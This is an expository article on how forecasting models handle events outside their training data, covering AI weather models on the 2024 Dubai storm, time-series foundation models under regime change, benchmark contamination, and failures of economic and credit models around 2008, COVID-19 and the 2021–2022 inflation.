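On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. The highest 24-hour rainfall in the United Arab Emirates was 259.5 mm, reportedly a national record (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's rain.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, studied how AI models forecast the storm. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the local maximum in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, which suggests its forecasts smooth out heavy rain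 at longer lead times.

A model could predict this rainfall by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai. It could also apply what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the study calls translocation. The training data included such storms, and the wettest storm of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north brought 126 mm in 12 hours.

To test whether GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on similar storms elsewhere, the team fine-tuned the model on altered data in which those storms never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, leaving the data for Dubai unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the city then fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed. The original forecast had therefore depended on storms elsewhere.

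The test is harsher than deleting the storms, because the altered data falsely taught the model that such storms bring at most 30 mm. It shows that GraphCast uses information from other regions, but it does not show exactly what GraphCast would have predicted if it had trained on no strong storms.

Dubai's rainfall was outside the local training range but within the global one, like the Western Pacific storms in the deletion experiment. GraphCast did worse near the top of the global range. For the five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023, which brought about 90 to 100 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included stronger examples. Training on similar events therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The Dubai case also doesn't show that AI models forecast better than physics-based ones, since ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast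 the storm quite accurately.

### Tracks and winds of tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether newer AI ensembles had overcome the weakness with cyclones. Part of the benchmark compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on the storms of 2025.

The team scored each track forecast by turning the storm positions in the ensemble's members into a probability map and calculating the map's log loss at the storm's actual position. FGN had the better score for about 90 percent of 41 storms. It also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

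The peak winds in FGN, the AI ensemble, were still too weak at short and medium lead times, while those in the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference. However, FGN reproduced the link between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data.

This benchmark tests events that are rare but still within the training range. It includes storms that reached hurricane strength, and FGN's training data contained many of those. Because the team chose storms by the strength they eventually reached, the results don't measure false alarms. Good track forecasts also don't show that a model can extrapolate, since large-scale winds that are not themselves rare steer most cyclones. The FourCastNet models trained without strong storms also forecast the tracks well. The persistent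 error in wind strength is closer to what we would expect from the deletion experiment, but FGN was trained on strong storms, so novelty can't be the only cause.

### Rainstorms withheld from a generator

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on storms beyond the training range, though for an easier task. The team's model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a rainstorm in southeast Texas and generates many possible continuations, which planners can use to test flood defences. The team wanted to know whether the model could go beyond the short, single-region rainfall records it works with.

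StormGen was trained without the 96 storm windows that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. It then generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4 percent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rainfall. This share did not fall steadily as storms became more severe.

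For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rainfall and produced 64 continuations. Over two watersheds north of downtown Houston, their median was 268 mm in the next 24 hours, with a one-in-ten chance of more than about 460 mm. The reference figure for the actual total was 168 mm, which was within the generated range but well below the median.

Unlike the cyclone benchmark, this tests combinations absent from training. But the team set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, using a definition of "extreme" drawn from the training data, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet, which makes it easier to reach the withheld region. It can supply examples of storms missing from the record, but Tsao and colleagues say that the frequency and size of its storms need calibration before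 anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

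## Pretrained forecasting models tested on new regimes

GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai drew on heavy storms elsewhere. Time-series foundation models extend this idea to almost any kind of series. They are large neural networks that developers pretrain on many series, such as electricity use, road traffic and web searches, and then apply to new ones. Examples include Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai. In zero-shot forecasting, the user gives the model a series' past values as input, called the context, and the model predicts the next values without retraining.

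A pretrained model may help the mortgage lender because, although house prices never fell in the lender's own records, the pretraining data may include many series that rose for decades and then dropped. Pretrained models also tend to do well when records are short, and the lender has few observations of a new regime just after a break. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Tan Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared zero-shot models with four classical methods on 30 datasets, varying how much data the classical methods could train on. The best zero-shot model beat the classical methods at every training size on 16 datasets. On eight others, the classical methods needed at least 20 percent of the training data to catch up, and on the remaining six they needed 5 percent or less.

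However, a model can use a short record more easily than a few new observations at the end of a long, outdated one, because after a break it also has to detect that most of its context no longer applies.

### How in-context adaptation works

The model's parameters stay fixed after pretraining, so it can adapt only by conditioning its forecast on the context. According to *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), some theoretical analyses treat the context as evidence that updates a prior learned in pretraining.

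How well a pretrained model adapts to a new regime depends on the breaks in its pretraining data, even when the context is the same. Suppose a series has long varied around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and its latest value is 6. In the pretraining data, a lasting break occurred at 2 percent of steps, and the new levels were normally distributed around the old one with a standard deviation of 4. A model that had learned these frequencies exactly would give a 90 percent chance of a break and forecast 5.4. If the breaks in pretraining were equally common but had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the chance would be 8 percent and the forecast 2.1. With no breaks in pretraining, the forecast would stay at 2.

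When the date of the break is unknown, the model has to consider many possible dates. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most of these models, can do this in a simple case. Each outcome is a weighted sum of some inputs plus noise, and the weights change once. The best forecast is then

ŷ = Σₖ αₖ mₖ

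where mₖ is the forecast based only on data after candidate date k, and αₖ is the probability that the break came at k, given the data.

In the paper's construction, the first layer computes running totals of the products of inputs and outcomes. For each candidate date of the change, an attention head, which retrieves information from earlier positions, looks up the total at that date. Subtracting it from the latest total gives the sums for the data after that date, which are all a regression needs. Later layers fit the regressions, calculate the probability of each date and average the forecasts. If the change is large compared with the noise, nearly all the probability goes to the true date, and the old data stop affecting the forecast. The paper's formula for the probabilities omits the fit to the data before each date because it wrongly treats that fit as a constant that cancels, but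 the running totals contain what is needed to include it.

Without any information about timing, this construction needs more attention heads as the context grows. If the date is known, one is enough.

### What knowing the date adds

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Dudley and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on sequences of 30 observations with a break between the 10th and the 20th, and tested them on 5,000 sequences with the break after the 12th. Transformers given only this range closely matched the ideal average over possible break dates. Their error still jumped at the break, to almost ten times that of a forecaster with no data about the new regime, and took several more observations to come back down.

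A transformer that received the date of the break in advance avoided this jump because it dropped the old rule immediately. It was also more accurate before the break, when the other models' predictions already allowed for a possible change. A transformer that received the date just after the break made one large error and then caught up.

Timing also helped on real data. The team gave an existing pretrained model records of infectious diseases in Thailand around changes in government policy, along with the distance in time to each change. Adding the timing cut the error by about 25 percent for forecasts made shortly before the change, and the benefit faded as new data arrived. Every version of the model, including the one without dates, received the expected direction of the effect, which a forecaster may not know.

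The theory covers only a single break in a linear relationship. The experiments also drew the new rule after each break from the same distribution as the training rules, so they did not test the model on kinds of rules absent from training.

### Series that cannot have been in training

In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, on 7,200 series they had generated. The series came from nine processes and had four lengths, from 24 to 200 values, which made 36 scenarios. Each method forecast the next 12 values. The table compares each method's average error with that of the best method in the same scenario. ARIMA, the strongest classical method, predicts from past values and past errors.

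| Method | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 1.14 | 2.22 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 1.27 | 3.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 1.37 | 3.50 |
| Theta (trend and smoothing) | 1.25 | 1.61 | 4.69 |
| Repeating the last value or season | 1.20 | 1.47 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was only slightly better than ARIMA in the typical scenario but much better in the worst one, which matters to a forecaster who doesn't know what regime is coming. Part of this advantage comes from scenarios with only two seasonal cycles, too few for the automatic classical methods to fit a seasonal pattern. Without those scenarios, ARIMA's worst ratio falls to 1.62. The four other foundation models in the study had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance.

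One of the nine processes contained a break, a jump in level of ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70 percent of the way through the context. This left about seven values at the new level in the shortest series and 60 in the longest. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods on this process. Its 80 percent intervals contained the outcome 83 to 89 percent of the time and were about half as wide as the classical ones, which the jump had inflated. This process tests how well a model forecasts after a break that it can see in the context. Ebrahim and colleagues left out breaks after the end of the context because no method could forecast them. Pretraining may have made breaks like this one familiar to TimesFM-3, since it included synthetic series, which often contain level shifts.

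The advantage did not last at longer horizons. The team requested 48-step forecasts for a set of series that had grown and then levelled off near 200. By the last step, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. ARIMA had less than half the error of any of these models, and repeating the last value gave an even lower error.

TimesFM-3 also outputs only the 10th to 90th percentiles of its forecast. A new regime with a 5 percent chance can lie entirely outside that range, so the lender can't read the regime's probability from the output.

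### Simple patterns the models miss

*Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on series from 28 simple processes. One was exponential growth, in which a series grows by the same percentage at every step and a simple regression can easily continue it. Chronos-2, Moirai and Datadog's Toto all reacted too weakly to this growth. Their forecasts of trends and cycles also leaned towards the historical mean, the same tendency that makes economic models fail after a location shift.

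The models made little use of leading indicators, which are among the few ways to anticipate a break. In one test, each model received a second series, an exact copy of the target shifted in time so that it contained the target's future values. On random walks, this lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of a forecast that repeats the last value, although the second series made a perfect forecast possible.

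On the Delaware River, changes in water level take about 14 hours to travel between two gauges 100 miles apart. Adding the second gauge's data reduced the error of an 840-parameter linear model by 24 percent and that of Chronos-2 by 6 percent. Chronos-2 had the lower error before the data was added, and the two models had about the same error afterward.

Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on exponential series improved its performance on those series by more than half on several measures, so its architecture can represent exponential growth. Fine-tuning on all the patterns at once brought only small gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture but acknowledge that longer or different training might help.

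*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tested pretrained models on a series with very little noise, whose slope alternated between +1 and −1 at fixed intervals. The models had to forecast the next 200 values from the previous 200. Chronos-2 failed to continue the pattern when each regime lasted 50 steps or more, and TimesFM-2.5 failed when each lasted 25 or more. With 50-step regimes, the 200 past values contain only three reversals, so Chronos-2 may have had too few examples. This explanation is weaker for TimesFM-2.5, which failed even with seven reversals. Jander and colleagues suggest that pretraining data dominated by trends and cycles may be the cause, but they did not test this.

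They also report that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a series to stay near its recent values. Part of this overestimate may come from comparing smooth forecasts with noisy data. For example, the best forecast of pure noise is a flat line, which looks more persistent than the noise.

Fast adaptation can be harmful when the recent data are wrong. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the context so that a series appeared to enter a new regime, with gaps in the data around the change, while the true future stayed in the old one. This multiplied TimesFM's squared error by more than 800 and Moirai's by more than 400. The error of an older type of neural network, trained on each dataset, rose by only 9 percent. On unaltered data, however, its average error over all the datasets was about 40 percent higher than TimesFM's. A false break can look exactly like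 a real one, so a model that ignores false breaks may also be slow to respond to real ones.

### How averages conceal failure in a rare regime

In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested two Chronos models and Moirai on traffic speeds from freeway sensors that often record congestion. They reported accuracy separately for each regime (regime-stratified scoring). A forecast period counted as free flow if speeds stayed above 55 mph, as congestion if they stayed below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise.

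Forecasts for an hour ahead had an average error of about 3 mph overall but 11 mph in transitions in the San Francisco Bay Area, and about 6 and 10 mph in Los Angeles. The Bay Area error in free flow was about 1.3 mph, which implies that transitions made up less than a fifth of the cases. If they made up 18 percent and free flow the rest, a new model could halve the free-flow error, add 2 mph to the transition error and still lower the overall average from 3.1 to 2.9 mph. A developer who compared only the averages would choose the model that was worse in transitions.

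Coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted interval, can hide failure in the same way. If intervals cover 94 percent of outcomes in nine tenths of cases and 55 percent in the rest, average coverage is still about 90 percent. In Bay Area transitions, the 90 percent intervals of Chronos-Bolt, a faster version of Chronos, covered only 55 percent of outcomes. Coverage for the other combinations of model and city ranged from 65 to 80 percent.

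When a road is close to its capacity, traffic may keep moving at about 65 mph or collapse to about 15. The models fail here because they tend to forecast a single peak between these speeds, so an interval from 30 to 50 mph can miss both likely outcomes. Wang and colleagues replaced some of each model's forecast samples with past outcomes from the same sensor, which raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage from 55 to 71 percent. The correction made intervals roughly 50 to 80 percent wider across the models, and it needs past examples of the missing outcome, which don't exist for an unobserved state.

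The forecaster's dilemma also applies here, because the study sorted cases by the speeds that followed. A simple lookup of past outcomes at similar speeds had about the same error in transitions as the pretrained models, so the 11 mph error does not show a weakness specific to pretraining. But the lookup's intervals covered about 82 percent of outcomes, so this sorting probably explains only part of Chronos-Bolt's shortfall in coverage. Sorting cases by what a forecaster knew at the time, such as current speed and time of day, would avoid the problem.

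### When the test data were in the training data

Developers take pretraining data from the same public archives that supply benchmarks, so a good score on an apparently new regime may partly reflect memorization. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets used by 22 models and found that only 6 percent had never appeared in any model's training data. Overlaps are hard to find because archives rename, rescale and combine datasets.

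Contamination can also be indirect, when the training data contain related series from the test period. Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on seven stock indices and hundreds of unrelated series, then used it to forecast the S&P 500, which they had withheld, through the COVID-19 crash of 2020. The average error up to the start of May was about 217 index points when the training indices ended in December 2019, and about 190 when they continued through December 2020. The model trained on the longer data appeared to handle the crash better because its training data included the same crash in other indices. Its advantage disappeared after the start of May.

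Direct contamination may matter less in some cases. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared Chronos's forecasts for rain gauges in its pretraining data with its forecasts for nearby gauges outside it, over the same years. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, they estimated that any advantage from being in the training data was less than about 5 to 6 percent of the log loss. They estimate that pretraining covered each day of these records about once. When they added exact copies of other rain records to the training data of a small Chronos model, they could detect an effect on its forecasts only after it had processed the copies 20 times. TimesFM also responded to near-copies and blends, so the result for Chronos may not apply to other models. The gauge comparison does not contradict the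 stock-market experiment, because both groups of gauges recorded many of the same storms, so comparing them leaves out most indirect contamination.

Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on data recorded after every model's training data ends. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, partly because a dataset held out today may end up in a later model's training data. But a gap between a model's scores on old and new data doesn't measure contamination, since the process may have changed. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall after June 2024 was easier for Chronos to forecast than rainfall in 2010–2014 at gauges outside its training data. This difference was about twice as large as the difference between gauges inside and outside the training data.

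Comparing different methods on the same new data avoids this problem. Ebrahim and colleagues did this with 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's real-world training data. ARIMA's average scaled error was 0.54 and TimesFM-3's was 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a few series, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much too far, which raised its average error.

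## Economic and financial forecasts across structural breaks

Past breaks in the economy are natural experiments on forecasting models, because banks and governments recorded their forecasts before the change and the outcomes are known. Weather researchers could delete storms from the training data and retrain, but nobody can rerun 2007 with different records, so several explanations tend to fit the same error.

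### House prices before 2008

In 2005, analysts of American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit histories) were in almost the same position as the hypothetical lender. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) reviews what five large banks wrote at the time. The banks' loan records mostly began around 1998 and contained no sustained fall in house prices. Nationally, house prices had fallen in only three calendar quarters since 1975 and never over a full year, at least before adjusting for inflation. In June 2005, one bank declined to project losses for price growth below 2.5 percent because the data behind its model contained no meaningful declines.

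A fall in house prices was therefore an unobserved state in the loan data, but some analysts still gave it a probability. In August 2005 another bank assigned a 50 percent probability to price growth slowing to 5 percent a year, 30 percent to faster growth, 15 percent to three years of flat prices, and 5 percent to a "meltdown" in which prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. It expected pools of that year's loans to lose 17.1 percent of their principal in the meltdown. Prices then fell slightly faster than in that scenario, and by 2008 the implied losses were 17 to 22 percent.

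Gerardi and colleagues split the growth of foreclosures f over time t into two factors, where p is the level of house prices:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The banks estimated the sensitivity of foreclosures to prices (df/dp) well but misjudged the path of prices (dp/dt). Most analysts expected price growth to slow to its long-run average, much as a forecasting model returns to an old mean. One bank reported signs of stabilization from December 2006 and put prices "near bottom" in September 2007, then announced double-digit declines in its next report.

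The banks could estimate how sensitive delinquency was to house prices without any price falls in their data because prices had risen at different speeds in different cities. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6 percent since the loans were made, 20 percent of borrowers were behind on payments. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen 87 percent and 2 percent of borrowers were behind. Extending one bank's estimates of this relationship to a 20 percent fall in prices gives a delinquency rate of 35 percent and losses of 4 percent by May 2008. The actual figures for a comparable set of loans were 37 percent and 3.4 percent, so the most similar past cases were a good guide to a price fall that the records lacked.

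Formal models extrapolated less well, but not badly. Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to Massachusetts home purchases from 2000–2004, when prices only rose, then supplied it with the actual later prices. It predicted about 85 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent among those who bought in 2005. Older data can include falling prices but still describe the wrong borrowers. Adding records back to 1990, which included a fall in prices, made the forecasts worse. The refitted model predicted only a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers, mainly because it estimated a different effect of having a subprime loan.

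The rating agency S&P made the opposite mistake to the banks, allowing for a large fall in house prices but greatly underestimating its consequences. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which house prices fell 30 percent over two years for half of a pool of loans and 10 percent for the rest, which was close to what happened. It projected lifetime losses of 5.8 percent and no downgrades of investment-grade securities. One of the banks ran the same scenario and got losses more than twice as high.

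### Lenders who stopped asking questions

Default models were already failing while house prices rose, so falling prices cannot be the whole explanation. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to subprime loans made in 1997–2000, using credit scores, loan size relative to house value, and the terms of the loan. They used it to predict what share of later borrowers would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6 percent would default, but 13.9 percent did. The gap grew to 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and 25.5 for 2006 loans.

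Rajan and colleagues blame a change in how lenders screened applicants. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to find out whether an applicant's job is safe or an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Investors who buy loans cannot verify such "soft" information, so they base the price only on what is in the loan file, and a lender that expects to sell has little reason to collect anything else. The share of subprime loans sold to investors rose from about 35 percent in 1997–2000 to about 70 percent afterwards.

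Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files, but 80 of them each have a 5 percent chance of defaulting and the other 20 each have a 40 percent chance. A lender that interviews everyone and rejects the 20 builds up records with a default rate of 5 percent. If it stops interviewing and lends to all 100, the default rate rises to 12 percent, although the recorded inputs are the same. This is concept drift caused by a change in incentives, as in Lucas's argument about policy.

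Several results support this account. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006, as would be expected if lenders had stopped using other information. The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, for whom an interview is most useful, and smaller for those who had fully documented their income. When Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to part of the early period and tested it on loans made in 1999 and 2000, the average error was about zero. About half of the main model's error remained when they refitted it each year and included the later change in each state's house prices.

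Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that the sale of loans caused the models to fail. They fitted models to American mortgages from each year between 2004 and 2016 and tested them on all the other years. A model fitted to house-purchase loans from 2006 predicted 37 percent too few defaults among those from 2007. When they gave the model the later figures for local house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates, the shortfall dropped to 12 percent. For refinancing loans, it dropped only from 52 to 32 percent.

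Models also failed after 2008, when the private market for packaged loans had almost vanished. A model fitted to loans from 2009, even when given later economic conditions, predicted 42 percent too many defaults among purchase loans from 2015 and 52 percent too many among refinancing loans. Kiefer and Mayock conclude that such models are unstable whenever economic conditions change, because the recorded variables no longer relate in the same way to the events that trigger default. Their result shows that models can fail without the sale of loans, but it does not rule out lenders' behavior as a cause of the earlier failure. Lenders became much stricter after the crisis, and if they also became stricter about things the files do not record, Rajan's mechanism would run in reverse and produce the same overprediction.

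Random forests, a more flexible method that combines the votes of many decision trees, usually did worse than standard regression. Training on a mixture of good and bad years made the regressions more stable but had little effect on the forests.

These studies agree more on their estimates than on their explanations. Knowing later economic conditions in advance would have removed between a third and most of the forecast error, depending on the loans. A lender that had included a fall in house prices in its model would still have held too few reserves.

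### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Its best-known hedge fund had lost 27 percent since the start of the year. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that if daily losses followed a normal distribution, a 25-standard deviation loss would be expected about once in 10¹³⁵ years. They quote a commentator who wrote that such events were supposed to happen once in 100,000 years, but that frequency corresponds to a daily loss of only about 5.4 standard deviations.

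A loss that has almost no probability under a model is evidence against that model. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows this with Bayes' rule and the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 after what two of its partners called a "10 sigma" event. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large has a probability of one in 1.3 × 10²³. Under a fat-tailed alternative, a Student-t distribution with the same scale and a tail exponent of 2, the probability is one in 203, or about 6 × 10²⁰ times as high. Someone who had given the alternative only one chance in ten billion before the loss should favour it by more than ten billion to one afterwards.

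The calculation compares two fixed distributions, so it rejects the normal curve without showing that a fat-tailed distribution should replace it. Viniar's "several days in a row" is a reason to doubt the fat-tail explanation, because a run of extreme values suggests that the distribution shifted. If the standard deviation of returns had risen to 25 times the old estimate, losses of the size he described would occur about one day in six. The estimate might also have been far too low from the start, and we can't tell from the remark alone which explanation is right.

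When Switzerland stopped holding down the value of its currency in January 2015, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described a "20-plus standard deviation" event, as the economist John Kay recounts. While a central bank limits an exchange rate's movements, the recorded standard deviation reflects that policy and gives almost no indication of how far the rate will move when the policy ends. The same was true of the Mexican peso, which was pegged to the dollar until 1976.

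### The pandemic and the inflation that followed

*Forecasting Facing Economic Shifts, Climate Change and Evolving Pandemics* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2021) points out that forecasts of 2020 employment or output made in December 2019 were dramatically wrong. No economic model could have predicted the pandemic from its own data. By February 2020, rapidly rising cases and deaths in Italy gave the rest of Europe a leading indicator, but the British government took no action until mid-March. Castle and colleagues had already listed six conditions for forecasting a break usefully, including that the relevant information exists in time and that some model uses it. After the pandemic, they added a seventh condition, that someone acts on the forecast.

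Several models then erred in the other direction, predicting a large rise in British unemployment in 2020. The rise did not come, because the government's furlough scheme paid firms to keep workers who had nothing to do. A model fitted to earlier recessions had no such scheme in its data.

The inflation of 2021–2022 was a second break. In May 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to rise slightly and briefly above its 2 percent target, and that November it expected a peak of about 5 percent. Inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022. Part of the error came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which happened after both forecasts and raised energy prices sharply. But inflation had passed the May forecast well before the invasion, so the war cannot explain all of the error.

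Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He found that its accuracy had worsened about as much as that of other central banks and British forecasters, which suggests a common shock more than a fault specific to the Bank's methods. He nevertheless recommended replacing or thoroughly rebuilding its main model, COMPASS. The Bank had abandoned its previous model and adopted COMPASS after the 2008 crisis, so two successive breaks had each discredited its main model.

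Bernanke also recommended that the Bank replace its fan charts, which show bands of probability around a central forecast, with alternative scenarios. A scenario can describe a state that past forecast errors do not reflect, as the "meltdown" scenario of 2005 did. By May 2025 the Bank was publishing two scenarios for inflation beside its central forecast. Rebuilding a model takes longer, and the new model will also be trained only on data from before the next break.

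Forecasters are easier to excuse for missing a break than for failing to adjust to it afterwards. Castle and colleagues report that Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility seriously misforecast productivity for 15 years. They estimate that underlying productivity growth, excluding the effect of extra capital, had dropped in 2005 from 1.3 percent a year to almost nothing. American professional forecasters overpredicted government bond yields for 25 years.

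### Robust forecasts on real data

Differencing and similar corrections, derived earlier, are meant to prevent such long runs of error. Castle, Doornik and Hendry tested these corrections in the 2021 paper and again in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (2024), comparing them with models that explicitly include past breaks. Software finds the breaks by adding a possible shift to the model at every date and keeping only the statistically significant ones. They also tested Cardt, an automatic method that averages three simple forecasts, damps recent trends, and refits a model to the result.

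The table gives the root mean squared errors of one-year-ahead forecasts for Britain, in percent or percentage points. The models of wages and unemployment used data from 1862 to 2009.

| Method | Wage growth, 2010–2018 | Unemployment, after 2009 | Productivity, 2008–2017 | Productivity, 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without breaks | 1.89 | 0.67 | 3.62 | 3.02 |
| Same model with breaks in level or trend | 3.36 | 0.65 | 3.00 | 1.13 |
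| Same model, with breaks in slope allowed | 2.59 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Differenced model without breaks | – | – | 1.92 | 0.57 |
| Cardt | 1.25 | – | 1.67 | 0.81 |

For productivity, differencing cut the forecast error of the model without breaks by about half overall, and by four fifths after the first two years. The differenced model also forecast more accurately than the model with explicit breaks, even though Castle and colleagues had chosen those breaks with hindsight, using data up to 2017. In 2008 the explicit model had to estimate the new trend from very few observations, while differencing didn't require an estimate.

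For wages, the model that included the breaks described the past far better than the model that ignored them, but its forecasts were much worse. Castle and colleagues explain that a series' mean can shift because the constant changes or because the multiplier on the previous value changes. If each value equals 5 plus 0.9 times the previous one, the long-run mean is 50. If the multiplier drops to 0.4, the mean drops to about 8, although the constant is still 5. A modeller who treats this as a simple drop in level gets the multiplier wrong, which makes later forecasts wrong too. Allowing the multiplier to change as well, at a break in 1974, cut the forecast error for unemployment by about 40 percent. It also improved the wage forecasts, but the model without breaks remained more accurate, and a simple autoregression, which predicts from the previous value alone, did better still, with an error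 of 1.68.

Each of these regressions used some data from the year it was predicting, such as the actual change in unemployment when predicting wages. Real forecasters don't have that data when they make their forecasts. Cardt used only past wages and had the smallest error.

A model with breaks also forecast monthly British GDP badly after the lockdowns. An autoregression fitted to 2019 and 2020 described the collapse poorly but forecast the following 18 months well. Adding seven automatically chosen shifts and outliers made the fit excellent but the forecasts very bad. Changes in the multiplier were not the reason in this case. Castle and colleagues eventually marked only the first months of lockdown as exceptional, which required judgement and a separate study of the pandemic's effects.

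The best correction can also depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. Castle and colleagues forecast how far daily carbon dioxide emissions in 2020 would fall below those of 2019. For the world total, a differenced autoregression had 0.66 times the error of an ordinary one at one day ahead, but 1.31 times at seven days. Another method, Cardt, had ratios of 1.29 and 0.63. For international aviation, where emissions collapsed and stayed low, the ratios were 0.27 and 0.57 for differencing, and 2.75 and 1.08 for Cardt. Differencing extends the latest movement, which is useful for the next day but can cause large errors over a week. An average of the two methods, with less weight on differencing at longer horizons, had much smaller errors than differencing alone.

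From March 2020, Doornik, Castle and Hendry also published forecasts of Covid-19 cases and deaths for about 50 countries, about 50 American states and, later, more than 300 English districts. They compared these with forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Their forecasts of deaths were very good, particularly early in the pandemic, when epidemiologists had little to put into their models. For cases, they call their performance "more average". In 2021 they missed the slowdown in British deaths because they had not adjusted the method for vaccination.

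*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) reports a similarly mixed result from Airbnb, Katz's employer. During the pandemic, the shares of bookings made different lengths of time ahead changed. Katz modelled this as a gradual move in one direction, with a size and speed estimated from the data, and compared it with a simpler model that gives each period its own fixed adjustment. The gradual model's 80 percent prediction intervals covered 79.6 percent of outcomes, while the simpler model's covered 66.1 percent. For the length of guests' stays, which moved and then partly moved back, the simpler model's coverage was closer to the target, at 83.0 percent against 85.7, and its point forecasts were more accurate in the region where the reversal was strongest. Katz supplied the approximate date of the break, so this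 was a test of adjusting to a known change.

### Feared breaks that never came

A single break counts more heavily against a forecast that gave it a lower probability. The losses of 1998 were so improbable under a normal curve that one event was enough to reject it. The bank that gave falling house prices a 5 percent chance is harder to judge. A fall would be three times as likely if the right figure in 2005 was 15 percent, so someone who had considered the two figures equally plausible should afterwards give a 75 percent probability to the higher one and 25 percent to the bank's.

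A fair test would collect every case where analysts gave a disaster a 5 percent chance and count how many of those disasters happened. Researchers instead study 2008 because it was a disaster, so the forecaster's dilemma applies here too.

Nobody keeps a list of feared breaks that never came, and such a list would be hard to interpret, because a warning that leads people to prevent the event looks the same in the record as a false alarm. Before 2000, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. They repaired the systems and little went wrong, which Castle and colleagues note left room to doubt that the danger had been real. The rise in British unemployment that models predicted for 2020 is a similar case.

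There are also far fewer separate breaks than observations. Kiefer and Mayock had millions of loans and 169 combinations of training and test years, but only one national collapse in house prices. The losses that Bear Stearns, UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup announced in 2007 came from one crisis, so they are not four independent failures of risk models.

A model trained on loans from the crisis can also overpredict defaults in a later recovery. Kiefer and Mayock's model, fitted to purchase loans from 2007 without any information about the later economy, predicted 4.6 times as many defaults among loans from 2015 as occurred. A lender that relied on it would have turned away many borrowers who went on to repay.

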